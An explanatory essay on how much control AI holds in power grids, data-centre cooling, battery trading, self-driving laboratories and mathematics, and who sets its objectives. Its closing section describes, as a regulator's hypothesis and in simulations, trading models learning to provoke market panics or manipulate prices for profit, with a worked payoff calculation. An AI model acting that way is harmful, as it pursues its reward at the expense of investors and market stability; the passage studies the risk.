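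OATI sponsored the conference session, so the announcement's phrase "industry-defining leap" is marketing. The announcement promises better awareness of the grid's condition and greater efficiency, but a tool that only reads and summarises could provide both. It doesn't show that the AI can switch equipment or approve an outage. The word "agentic" isn't evidence of this either, since an agent may do no more than search several databases in turn.

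Other grid operators describe the same cautious approach. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of real-time insights and recommendations that help its staff decide faster. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, concluded from its own trials that AI's enormous potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

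Cybersecurity rules give grid operators a practical reason to keep AI assistants away from the controls. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains that any system with access to the grid's critical computers must pass strict checks on access, vulnerabilities and changes to its software. Passing these checks may be difficult for a model that its supplier updates every few weeks. An assistant that reads a copy of the data and sends nothing back is much easier to approve.

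### What the reliability regulator has done

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power networks. In 2024 it published a non-binding white paper that treats AI and machine learning in real-time operations as tools to support operators. NERC's binding standards already require grid operators to staff real-time operations with certified people, but they don't stop those people from relying on software.

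Since then, NERC has joined an effort to define how much authority an AI system in a utility should have. In August 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit, launched a project called SAFERai.power. According to EPRI (2026), the project's framework will include autonomy levels, ways AI systems can fail, guardrails, tiers of use and an open-source tool for assessing whether a system is ready to deploy. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM, Microsoft, Nvidia and many large utilities among the founding members. Companies that sell or use AI are therefore helping to write the test for it. They know the equipment best, but they also have an interest in a test their products can pass.

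NERC's most prominent recent work on AI treats it as a large consumer of electricity. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that proposed standards, which advanced in October 2026, would require data centres and other computing sites that draw 50 MW or more from high-voltage lines to meet reliability requirements. The standards don't govern AI that helps to run the grid.

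### Cooling data centres

By 2018, Google had given an AI system direct control of industrial cooling equipment in data centres. A data centre's computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. This equipment has dozens of settings that interact, and the best combination changes with the weather and the computing load.

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how much energy each combination of settings would use. Staff at a live data centre then tried the recommended settings. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% compared with periods when it was switched off.

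That figure covers only cooling, which is a small part of an efficient data centre's electricity use. Google reported a matching 15% reduction in total overhead, which also includes losses in electrical equipment. At a site whose computers use 100 MW and whose overhead is another 12 MW, a ratio close to Google's average at the time, a 15% cut in overhead saves 1.8 MW, or 1.6% of the site's total. That is still a lot of money for a company that uses as much electricity as Google.

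The 2016 system gave advice, while its 2018 successor supervised the local control system by sending it instructions. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would use the least energy within safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. According to Google, energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% some months later, measured against the sites' past performance. Google's engineers deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, giving up some possible savings for safety.

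These are a company's own figures about its own product, and a historical baseline can mislead if equipment or workloads change in the meantime. Savings were smaller in a later trial, a joint project with the equipment maker Trane. Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning saved about 9% at one commercial building and 13% at another. The developers were again reporting on their own system, but they also described their difficulties with evaluation, learning from past data and keeping to the constraints. Buildings differ in how much energy they waste, so the smaller savings don't show that the technology had become worse.

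### Batteries that set their own prices

A grid battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. If its operator buys 200 MWh at $20 per MWh, the electricity costs $4,000. The battery loses 15% in storage, which leaves 170 MWh to sell. At an early-evening price of $80 per MWh, that brings in $13,600, for a profit of $9,600 before wear on the battery.

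The software has to decide whether to take that price. If its model predicts $120 later in the evening, it can offer the power at $110 now, so that the battery doesn't sell until the price rises. If the price instead falls to $50, the battery earns only $8,500, and the mistaken forecast has cost its owner $5,100.

People set the battery's limits, such as how often it may charge in a day and how much energy it must keep in reserve. The AI software chooses offers within those limits and can revise its offers every few minutes in some markets. A trader can supervise the software's strategy over a day but is unlikely to check each offer. The software chooses the asking price, but the market operator's program still determines whether the battery runs, using a published rule for accepting offers. When a battery's offer sets the market price, the software's decision affects everyone who buys power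 at that price.

Mondaq lists bidding into power markets first among generators' current uses of AI, but gives no figures for how common it is. The best-known product is probably Tesla's Autobidder, which Tesla says it has used at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. The engineering firm Aurecon, working for Hornsdale's owner, estimated that the battery saved the Australian market A$116 million in 2019 by making it cheaper to keep the grid stable. The estimate compares the grid with and without the battery, so it does not isolate the AI's effect. Measuring that would require comparing the battery's profits under the AI with its profits under simpler trading rules, and owners have little reason to publish that comparison.

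### Homes and cars as one power plant

A virtual power plant is a fleet of small devices, such as home batteries and electric cars, that one company operates together. A driver might plug in at 6 p.m. and ask for 30 kilowatt-hours by 7 a.m. At 7 kilowatts, charging takes a little over four hours, so the company's software can choose the cheapest times within the thirteen-hour window. The driver sets the deadline, but no one in the household supervises the software's choices. The stakes for one car are small, but a company with 100,000 cars can raise or lower demand by 700 megawatts at once, and many devices reacting together can cause problems that a single device would not.

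These fleets can supply power on a large scale. In a test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 Californian home batteries fed the grid an average of 535 MW between 7 and 9 p.m., according to the consultancy Brattle. That is as much as a medium-sized gas plant supplies. However, the test provides little evidence about AI, because a simple instruction to discharge at seven o'clock would have been enough.

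When the Kogan Creek power station failed in October 2019, the grid's frequency dropped, and home batteries in South Australia responded immediately. Each battery measured the frequency and followed a fixed rule, much as a governor does. AI is more useful for slower choices, such as how much energy to keep in each battery for its owner to use in the evening.

RAND's researchers estimated what AI might contribute by modelling one very cold week in Europe. In the model, automatic control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and lowered average costs by around 10%. Software that moved consumption to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine, hardly changed prices but improved reserves and smoothed out swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Reserves are worth the most in such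 a difficult week, so these results don't show what a utility would save over a year.

### What utilities use now

In October 2026, utilities were mainly using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Both are forms of advice. Wilden reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. New York's regulators have warned that utilities' growing dependence on AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

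Industry surveys measure interest in AI better than they measure how much it controls. The trade magazine POWER cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewable energy. AI was a strategic focus for 96% of them, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it. According to the magazine, utilities are testing tools such as cameras that spot cracked poles and chatbots that tell customers when their power will return. A company can use AI for both tasks and count as an adopter without letting it operate any grid equipment.

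The Bank of England's survey of finance distinguishes AI that advises from AI that acts, but no public figures do this for the electricity industry. Regulators have only begun to ask how utilities use AI. According to Mondaq, Arizona's was the only state commission that had opened a formal examination of AI across the energy industry by August 2026. It asked electricity, gas and water utilities about AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, but not in real-time operation, where mistakes would do the most immediate damage.

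### What the United States is funding

The US government is funding planning as well as tools for the control room. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme that began in November 2025, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. It had 297 projects across all fields at the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the grid projects include tools to help manage operations and support operators in real time.

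The planning projects address the long wait to connect new power plants and large consumers to the grid. In POWER's *The Genesis Mission*, the programme's director, Dario Gil, cites grid operators as saying that 80% to 90% of connection applications contain deficiencies. The department is developing AI agents that help applicants correct these before they apply, which could let the engineering studies start up to a year sooner. The official target is to make connection decisions up to 100 times faster, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* (2026).

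The other project, GridFM, would speed up the studies themselves. Before a grid operator connects a new factory, its engineers calculate how power would flow through the network under many conditions, including the failure of each important line. GridFM is a neural network that learns to imitate those calculations. According to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*, Brookhaven National Laboratory leads the work with a three-year award of $14.2 million, and the goal is to run a billion simulations of new demand in a day. Gil expects GridFM to calculate power flows about 100 times faster than current methods.

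A neural network that quickly imitates the full calculation can still be wrong about the rare case that overloads a line. Engineers could use it to search millions of cases and then rerun the most worrying ones with the full calculation. That would catch false alarms, but it would miss dangerous cases that the network had wrongly marked as safe, because those would not be rerun.

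## What AI decides in scientific research

In some laboratories, software now chooses experiments and robots run them without a person approving each one. Scientists have found it much harder to automate judging whether a result is correct and new. A trade or a dispatch instruction takes effect once a machine carries it out, but an experiment produces a claim that other scientists have to decide whether to believe.

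### Propose, run, measure, update

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots perform them and the results guide the next choice. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, applies the term only where software both selects the experiments and interprets them in a closed loop, which excludes a robot that works through a list of tests someone wrote in advance. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, but that figure alone is not enough to tell whether people or software chose them.

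Suppose a chemist wants to increase the yield of a reaction, meaning the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum possible. She chooses the ingredients and the ranges of temperature, time and concentration that the software may explore, which make up the search space. The software proposes a recipe, robots run the reaction, and an instrument measures the yield. The software then updates its statistical model with the result and proposes another recipe.

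Choosing the next recipe used to be the chemist's job. For each untried recipe x, the model gives a predicted yield μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is the standard deviation of the prediction. A common rule picks the recipe with the highest score:

score(x) = μ(x) + κ·σ(x)

The number κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets in a recipe's score. Suppose the model predicts that recipe A will yield 60%, give or take 2, and recipe B 55%, give or take 10. With κ = 1, A scores 62 and B scores 65, so the robots run B, although its predicted yield is lower. The two scores are equal at κ = 0.625, and below that the software would choose A.

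Running B makes sense because the chemist wants the best recipe, not a good average. If the errors follow a bell curve, B has about a 16% chance of yielding more than 65%, while A has less than a 1% chance. The software can also learn more from B, since it can already roughly predict A's yield.

Suppose the robots run B and measure a yield of 48%, with a measurement error of 2 points. The model combines this with its earlier prediction and now predicts a yield of about 48% for B, give or take 2. B's score falls to about 50, so the software chooses A next. The model also predicts similar yields for similar recipes, so it lowers its predictions for recipes close to B. This can keep the laboratory from running several other recipes with poor yields.

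Other rules balance the same two considerations differently. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes a laboratory that adjusts five conditions of an enzyme reaction. Its developers compared several algorithms in simulation before using the robots, and the best one used "expected improvement", the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best yield so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. If the best yield so far is 60%, the expected improvement is 0.8 points for A and 2.0 points for B, so this rule also picks B.

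Under either rule, the software has a great deal of freedom in how it pursues the goal, but it can't propose an ingredient the chemist left out or decide that yield was the wrong thing to measure.

### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, use a five-level scale that researchers adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
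|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Helps with single tasks | Plan, connect and interpret the work | Liquid-handling robot |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as writing a protocol | Direct the research | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Runs cycles of experiments and learns from each | Supply the hypothesis and deal with anomalies | A mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days |
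| 4. High autonomy | Also writes protocols and revises hypotheses | Supply the first hypotheses, goals and plans | Adam and Eve |
| 5. Full autonomy | Carries out the whole scientific method | Set broad goals, restock and maintain | None |

Most self-driving laboratories were at Level 3 when Tobias and Wahab published their review in July 2025, and the highest level described in the scientific literature was Level 4. Tobias has since told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching Level 5, but this is his impression, not a documented case.

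Tobias and Wahab describe a second scale, which rates the robots and the software separately. It covers whether a person or a computer sets the search space, and which of them selects each experiment. Computers select the experiments from quite low levels upwards, but people set the search space at every level below the fifth. People therefore still set the search space in the most advanced laboratories described in the review.

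The loop is older than most publicity suggests. By 1988, chemists had built a robotic system that adjusted the quantity of a reagent and the reaction time to increase the yield, which was enough for Level 3. Adam, which King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, represented competing hypotheses in formal logic and chose experiments to distinguish between them. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through repeated cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. King traces today's self-driving laboratories mainly to Eve, because most of them search for the best recipe or compound and don't test explanations.

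A laboratory's autonomy level indicates how much it does without help, not how often its results are correct. Tobias and Wahab put the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, at Level 4 and reported that it had made 71% to 74% of its target materials. The A-Lab's team has since lowered the reported success rate.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders, which could be useful in products such as batteries. Its first results, published in *Nature* in November 2023, attracted wide attention because the team reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

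*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked. The target materials came from databases of compounds that physics calculations predicted would be stable. A machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, and a second model proposed a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Two more models estimated which compounds the product contained. If the target made up less than half of it, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

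This last algorithm relied more on chemistry than on a general score for uncertainty. It recorded which pairs of compounds reacted and avoided routes that stopped halfway at a stable compound. In one case, a different route raised the yield of a calcium iron phosphate by about 70%. However, by the team's corrected figures, 30 of the 36 materials it now counts as successes came from the recipes based on published work, and the other six needed the loop. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target.

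Two groups of chemists, at Princeton and University College London, reviewed the A-Lab's results one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) praised the robotics and the choice of recipes but concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Part of their objection concerns X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. But different crystals can produce the same pattern, so a good match doesn't prove the model is correct. Leeman and colleagues argue that automated refinement isn't yet reliable and that many of the A-Lab's patterns matched known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than the supposed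 new ones.

The other part concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal containing two metals, each metal has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one, the two share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets lists only ordered structures, because the underlying calculations can't represent a fraction of an atom. A program can therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when chemists have known the disordered version for years. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

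They also proposed a stricter test. If a chemist heats three elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, she should first check whether simpler known compounds such as XY and YZ could explain the pattern, and claim a new material only if they can't. The A-Lab's software mainly looked for evidence that it had made its target, rather than checking whether known compounds could explain the result.

In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues conceded that their claims of novelty could be misinterpreted. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%, and the title refers to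 "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The correction withdraws the claim of novelty, but the two sides still disagree about what the A-Lab made. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues may count the same powder as a known compound. The rest is about evidence. The A-Lab's team maintains that in all 36 cases, only a model that includes the target fits the X-ray pattern satisfactorily. Independent reviewers checked that analysis, so it is stronger than the original automated one, but X-ray patterns alone may not settle some cases.

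The confusion over disorder extends beyond one laboratory. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, warns that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. He discusses Microsoft's MatterGen, which predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When chemists made it, the metals were disordered.

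The A-Lab still runs through the night and now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. Its staff set the direction of the research. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop and alert a graduate student, who can respond remotely. This supervision is workable for mechanical faults, but a misread X-ray pattern may look like any other result and set off no alert.

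### GPT-5 and cheaper proteins

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a result that is easier to measure. They connected GPT-5, a language model, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and gave it the goal of making a protein more cheaply. The protein glows green, so instruments can estimate the amount from the brightness.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. The mixture contains DNA, an extract of broken-up bacteria and many other ingredients, such as salts and energy sources. Changing one ingredient can alter the effect of another, and there are too many combinations to test them all.

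In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each in four copies, plus controls. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out, but it didn't check whether an experiment was dangerous. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

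The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another team had recently achieved. It was cheaper because each litre cost 23% less (about $1,283, down from $1,676) and yielded 27% more protein (3.04 grams, up from about 2.4).

It isn't clear how much of this GPT-5 achieved by itself. After the third round, Ginkgo's scientists switched to a different DNA design, improved the way they prepared the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the other team's paper. Costs and yields then improved sharply, but the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The $698 comes from the other team's published figures, not from a side-by-side test, so differences between the two laboratories may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would have given the same improved DNA and extract to human experts or to an ordinary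 optimisation program.

Besides proposing combinations, GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients in its notebook entries, and several ended up in the best mixtures. The selection rule described above can't do this because it only chooses among ingredients that someone has already listed. But the scientists still decided whether to buy what GPT-5 suggested, so they kept control of the search space.

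The number of experiments is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480. OpenAI acknowledges that the team tested only one protein in one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls these limitations significant. The cost reduction still holds, but it is a result about one recipe rather than biology in general.

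### The AI X-ray scientist

A language-model agent can also operate a single instrument for human researchers. *An Agentic Artificially Intelligent X-ray Scientist* (Chen, Petsch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with access to X-ray equipment. The agent plans a task, carries it out, analyses the result and tries again until it reaches its goal. It can change its plan while the experiment is running, according to *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026). The US Department of Energy funded the project in collaboration with SLAC, one of its national laboratories.

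The "AI scientist" had a narrower role than its name suggests. The study concerned aligning samples at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-ray beams, according to the Texas Materials Institute. Before the main measurement, someone has to move and rotate the sample until the beam strikes it correctly, which takes skill and expensive time. The task also suits an agent well because the detector's signal helps show whether each adjustment has worked. MGHPCC's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026) describes the system as an assistant that leaves researchers free to ask the big questions and design the experiments.

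Chen and colleagues showed that an existing language model, connected to the instrument through a standard software interface, could do skilled work at a large facility, which is the newer part of their contribution. They also present their work as the first demonstration of an AI agent that plans and executes experimental tasks, analyses the results and iterates towards a scientific goal. That claim is hard to accept unless "agent" is defined narrowly, since Adam did something similar years earlier. King also describes Coscientist, a 2023 system that used language models to design and perform chemistry tasks with automated equipment.

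### Candidate results and established discoveries

The A-Lab case shows why it matters to separate producing candidate results from establishing discoveries. A candidate result might be a discovery, such as an unfamiliar powder or a proof that looks complete. To establish a discovery, scientists have to show that the result is correct, that nothing already known explains it and that nobody found it before. The A-Lab produced its candidates in 17 days, but the dispute over what they were took more than two years, and people settled most of it by examining the diffraction patterns themselves.

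In some fields, AI and robots can produce candidate discoveries automatically, within limits that people set, but they have automated only parts of the process of establishing a discovery. A self-driving laboratory measures its own results. For a simple quantity such as a protein's brightness, that measurement may be enough to show that one mixture is better than another, but it can't show that the result is new or will hold in other laboratories.

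Automated checking of results has gone furthest in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Lean's software checks that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones. This check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether anyone can run the model again.

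Lean checks the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the theorem mathematicians have in mind. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0. A careless translation of a theorem about subtraction could therefore be true in Lean for a trivial reason. A mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, although that is usually much quicker than checking the whole proof. She also has to determine whether the theorem is new and interesting.

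The manuscripts without Lean proofs are only candidate results until specialists check them. OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If one reviewer needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take almost 14 years. When a model writes proofs faster than people can check them, review becomes the bottleneck, unless the model also writes proofs that a machine can check.

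Most research questions have no automatic checker like Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering work themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers assessed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the failure doesn't seem specific to one company's model.

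Two cases are too few to give a failure rate. The judges had already worked out their own answers to the questions and may have preferred their own approach, but few people were better placed to notice a weak experiment or a conclusion that didn't follow. The test suggests that an agent can write the code, run the experiments and produce a complete result without producing research that experts accept. Anyone who judges such systems only by whether they finish the job would miss this problem.

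### Credit for an enzyme system

Even when a discovery is real, it can be hard to tell how much of it came from the AI. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

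Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" doesn't mean that Claude worked alone. If Claude recognised the system from raw data, that would be evidence that AI can find something important that specialists had overlooked. But if the Copenhagen group had already given it the central idea, Claude may have done little more than confirm or extend their work. Further experiments on the enzymes can't show which happened, because the biology would be the same either way.

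A dated record of what Claude received and produced for the enzyme system could show what it added, though authorship would also depend on who can take responsibility for the work. The protein project has a similar record for a few of its ingredients. Smith and colleagues report that GPT-5 proposed several of them in its notebook before anyone gave it the paper in which the other team had used them. GPT-5 could still have picked up the ideas from older research in its training data, but it didn't copy them from that paper during the experiment.

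## Who chooses the objective, and what it leaves out

People set the goals of almost all the systems described so far. A trader picks how urgently to sell, a market operator writes the rule for choosing power plants, and a chemist decides to measure yield. The argument for treating these choices as a matter of governance has three premises:

1. An AI system pursues the objective that people give it.
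2. Any objective ranks some people's interests above others'.
3. Anyone who ranks other people's interests owes them a justification and a way to challenge the ranking.

If all three premises hold, whoever sets an AI system's objective owes the people it affects a justification and a right of challenge. Each premise is roughly right but has exceptions.

### Wrong objectives and unfair ones

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech on AI and financial markets, uses the term model failure for cases where a system fails to pursue its objective. His example is an image classifier that confidently relabelled a panda as a gibbon after researchers altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice. He contrasts this with misspecification, where the system does what its owners asked, but they realise they asked for the wrong thing. A demand forecast trained to minimise average error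 is misspecified if the grid operator fears shortages much more than surpluses.

Developers can tune a model by showing people pairs of outputs and asking which they prefer. Hall points out that this produces a reward function that nobody knows. The first premise therefore fits an optimisation program, whose objective is a written formula, better than it fits an agent built on a language model. This doesn't excuse the deployer, who chose to use a system without knowing what it would pursue.

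Neither of Hall's categories covers an objective that gives its owners what they want but treats someone else badly. One way to tell an unfair objective from a badly specified one is to show the results to the person who set it. If she says she never wanted those results, the specification was bad, and better measurement or testing may fix it. If she is satisfied but the people affected object, the objective may be unfair, and engineers can't settle that by making the system more accurate.

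### Sharing a shortage of 100 MW

The second premise is too broad. An agent that aligns a sample in an X-ray beam isn't ranking anyone's interests, because everyone involved wants the sample aligned. Ranking becomes unavoidable when people want more of something than is available.

Suppose a grid is 100 MW short for two hours, and the operator has to cut supply to two districts that use 200 MW each. Northside is mostly offices and workshops, and Southside is mostly homes. An operator who wants the cheapest solution needs to put a price on an outage. The usual price is the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they go without.

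Economists estimate the value of electricity lost in an outage by asking customers what they would pay to avoid one or what compensation they would accept. For businesses, they can also divide the value of a firm's output by the electricity it uses. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated this value at an average of about £17,000 per MWh for British homes and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays, hundreds of times the usual wholesale price of electricity.

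The operator can add this value to the dispatch calculation, which then has to

minimise Σ cᵢ·gᵢ + Σ vⱼ·sⱼ

subject to Σ gᵢ + Σ sⱼ = D

As before, cᵢ is the price of power from plant i, gᵢ is its output and D is demand. The new symbols are sⱼ, the supply cut in district j, and vⱼ, the value of lost load there. In effect, the program treats an outage as a very expensive power plant, used only when the cheaper plants can't deliver any more.

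Let v be $20,000 per MWh in Northside and $5,000 in Southside. The table compares the least-cost rule with an equal split, assuming the operator rotates the cuts so that everyone in a district loses power for the same length of time.

| | Least-cost rule | Equal-share rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in Northside | None | 50 MW |
| Cut in Southside | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Time without power, Northside | None | 30 minutes |
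| Time without power, Southside | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Estimated cost of the outage | $1.0 million | $2.5 million |

The argument for the least-cost rule is that it reduces total losses by $1.5 million compared with an equal split. It saves Northside $2 million and costs Southside an extra $500,000, so Northside could compensate Southside in full and still come out $1.5 million ahead. But the program only determines where to cut, so Southside bears the whole loss unless someone also arranges the payment.

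The estimates themselves may be unfair to Southside. A family with little money can't pay much to avoid an outage, however badly it would suffer. The operator could correct for this by counting each dollar lost in Southside as w dollars, and would then cut Northside instead once w exceeded 4. Some economists set such weights in inverse proportion to income. With those weights, the operator would cut Northside if Southside's incomes were less than a quarter of Northside's.

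The least-cost rule is also all-or-nothing. If the two values were $5,000 and $5,100, it would still put the entire cut on Southside, to save $10,000 compared with an equal split. If the values never changed, ten such shortages would leave each Southside customer without power for a total of ten hours, while Northside's customers would have no outages. If a machine-learning model updated the values every month, a small revision could move the whole outage to the other district without anyone deciding to move it.

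If the operator wants the lowest total cost, the objective is correctly specified, but Southside objects that it is unfair. Equal shares aren't neutral either, since they put equal treatment ahead of avoiding $1.5 million in losses. If the districts used different amounts of power, the operator would also have to choose between cutting equal megawatts and cutting equal percentages.

Real operators seldom rank districts this way. They commonly use a single value of lost load and divide emergency cuts among local utilities roughly in proportion to demand. The utilities then exempt circuits that serve hospitals and other essential sites. This approach can also produce very unequal results. In Texas in February 2021, so many circuits were exempt that some utilities couldn't rotate outages among the rest, and some homes had no power for days.

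### Choices already made in public

One reply to the whole argument is that people already make these choices openly through market rules, tariffs and company boards, so an AI system that applies them raises no new question. This reply is strong in energy, where most large American grid operators file their market rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and people can object before the commission decides. Southside's residents would need to hear about the proceeding in time and have someone to argue their case, but they wouldn't need a new right to challenge the software. A published formula is also easier to check than a control-room engineer's judgement.

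However, the published rule may leave out some important choices. It can require the operator to minimise cost while a consultant estimates the value of lost load and a model forecasts demand. The consultant's method and the measure used to train the model might never come up at a hearing.

Company boards are less open than regulators, since directors set objectives in private and answer mainly to shareholders. A borrower who dislikes one lender's cut-off has some protection because she can try another lender, but a household can't choose another local grid. The third premise is therefore strongest where people can't leave. It also applies more naturally to rules than to single decisions. Nobody can hold a hearing in the few minutes before a grid fails, so people have to challenge the rule beforehand or the result afterwards.

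### Could a model learn that market stress pays?

Trading firms keep their objectives private, and a market panic can hurt people who have never dealt with those firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports the Financial Policy Committee's concern that trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely.

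A trading model might make a market panic more likely because it can profit from one. Suppose it makes $100,000 on a calm day and $1 million on a day of panic, when prices swing widely and few others are willing to trade. Panics normally occur on 1% of days, but the model can raise the chance to 3% by selling heavily into a falling market, at a cost of $5,000. The extra two percentage points are worth 0.02 × $900,000 = $18,000, so the model gains $13,000 on average after the cost. This calculation excludes the losses of pension funds and other investors because they aren't part of the model's objective.

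The idea appeared a year earlier in Hall's speech, as a thought experiment about a trading program he called "Flo". Flo makes money by predicting what other traders will do rather than by working out what an asset is worth. Hall stressed that he was describing possible future systems and had seen nothing like this in the market. He noted that human traders already have the same incentive, which regulators deal with through rules against market abuse. Flo's incentive could be harder to spot because it might become visible only when a shock hit.

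The concern is still a hypothesis, and neither Hall nor the Committee cites a real case. In 2025 the Bank found that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Firms were experimenting with them but worried about scarce data and unpredictable losses. The Bank also said that AI that manages risk better could make panicked selling less likely.

The experiments so far test a weaker claim, that a program rewarded only for profit can discover manipulation. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) used reinforcement learning to model "spoofing", in which a trader misleads others by placing orders she intends to cancel. The researchers built the agent to simulate a spoofer, so the study couldn't show whether an ordinary profit-seeking program would start spoofing on its own.

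*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market with one learning agent, a neural network, among small investors who tend to copy one another. Nobody programmed the agent to manipulate prices, but it learned to do so in a repeating cycle because that was profitable.

The title refers to a common finding that an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. A simplified example shows how this could reward manipulation. Suppose an order for q shares moves the price by √q cents and the effect lasts. An agent buys 400 shares in 16 orders of 25. Each order raises the price by 5 cents, so the price rises 80 cents in total and the agent pays an average of 42.5 cents above the starting price. It then sells all 400 shares at once, which lowers the price by only 20 cents, so it sells at 60 cents above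 the starting price. The agent makes 17.5 cents a share, or $70, without knowing anything about the company.

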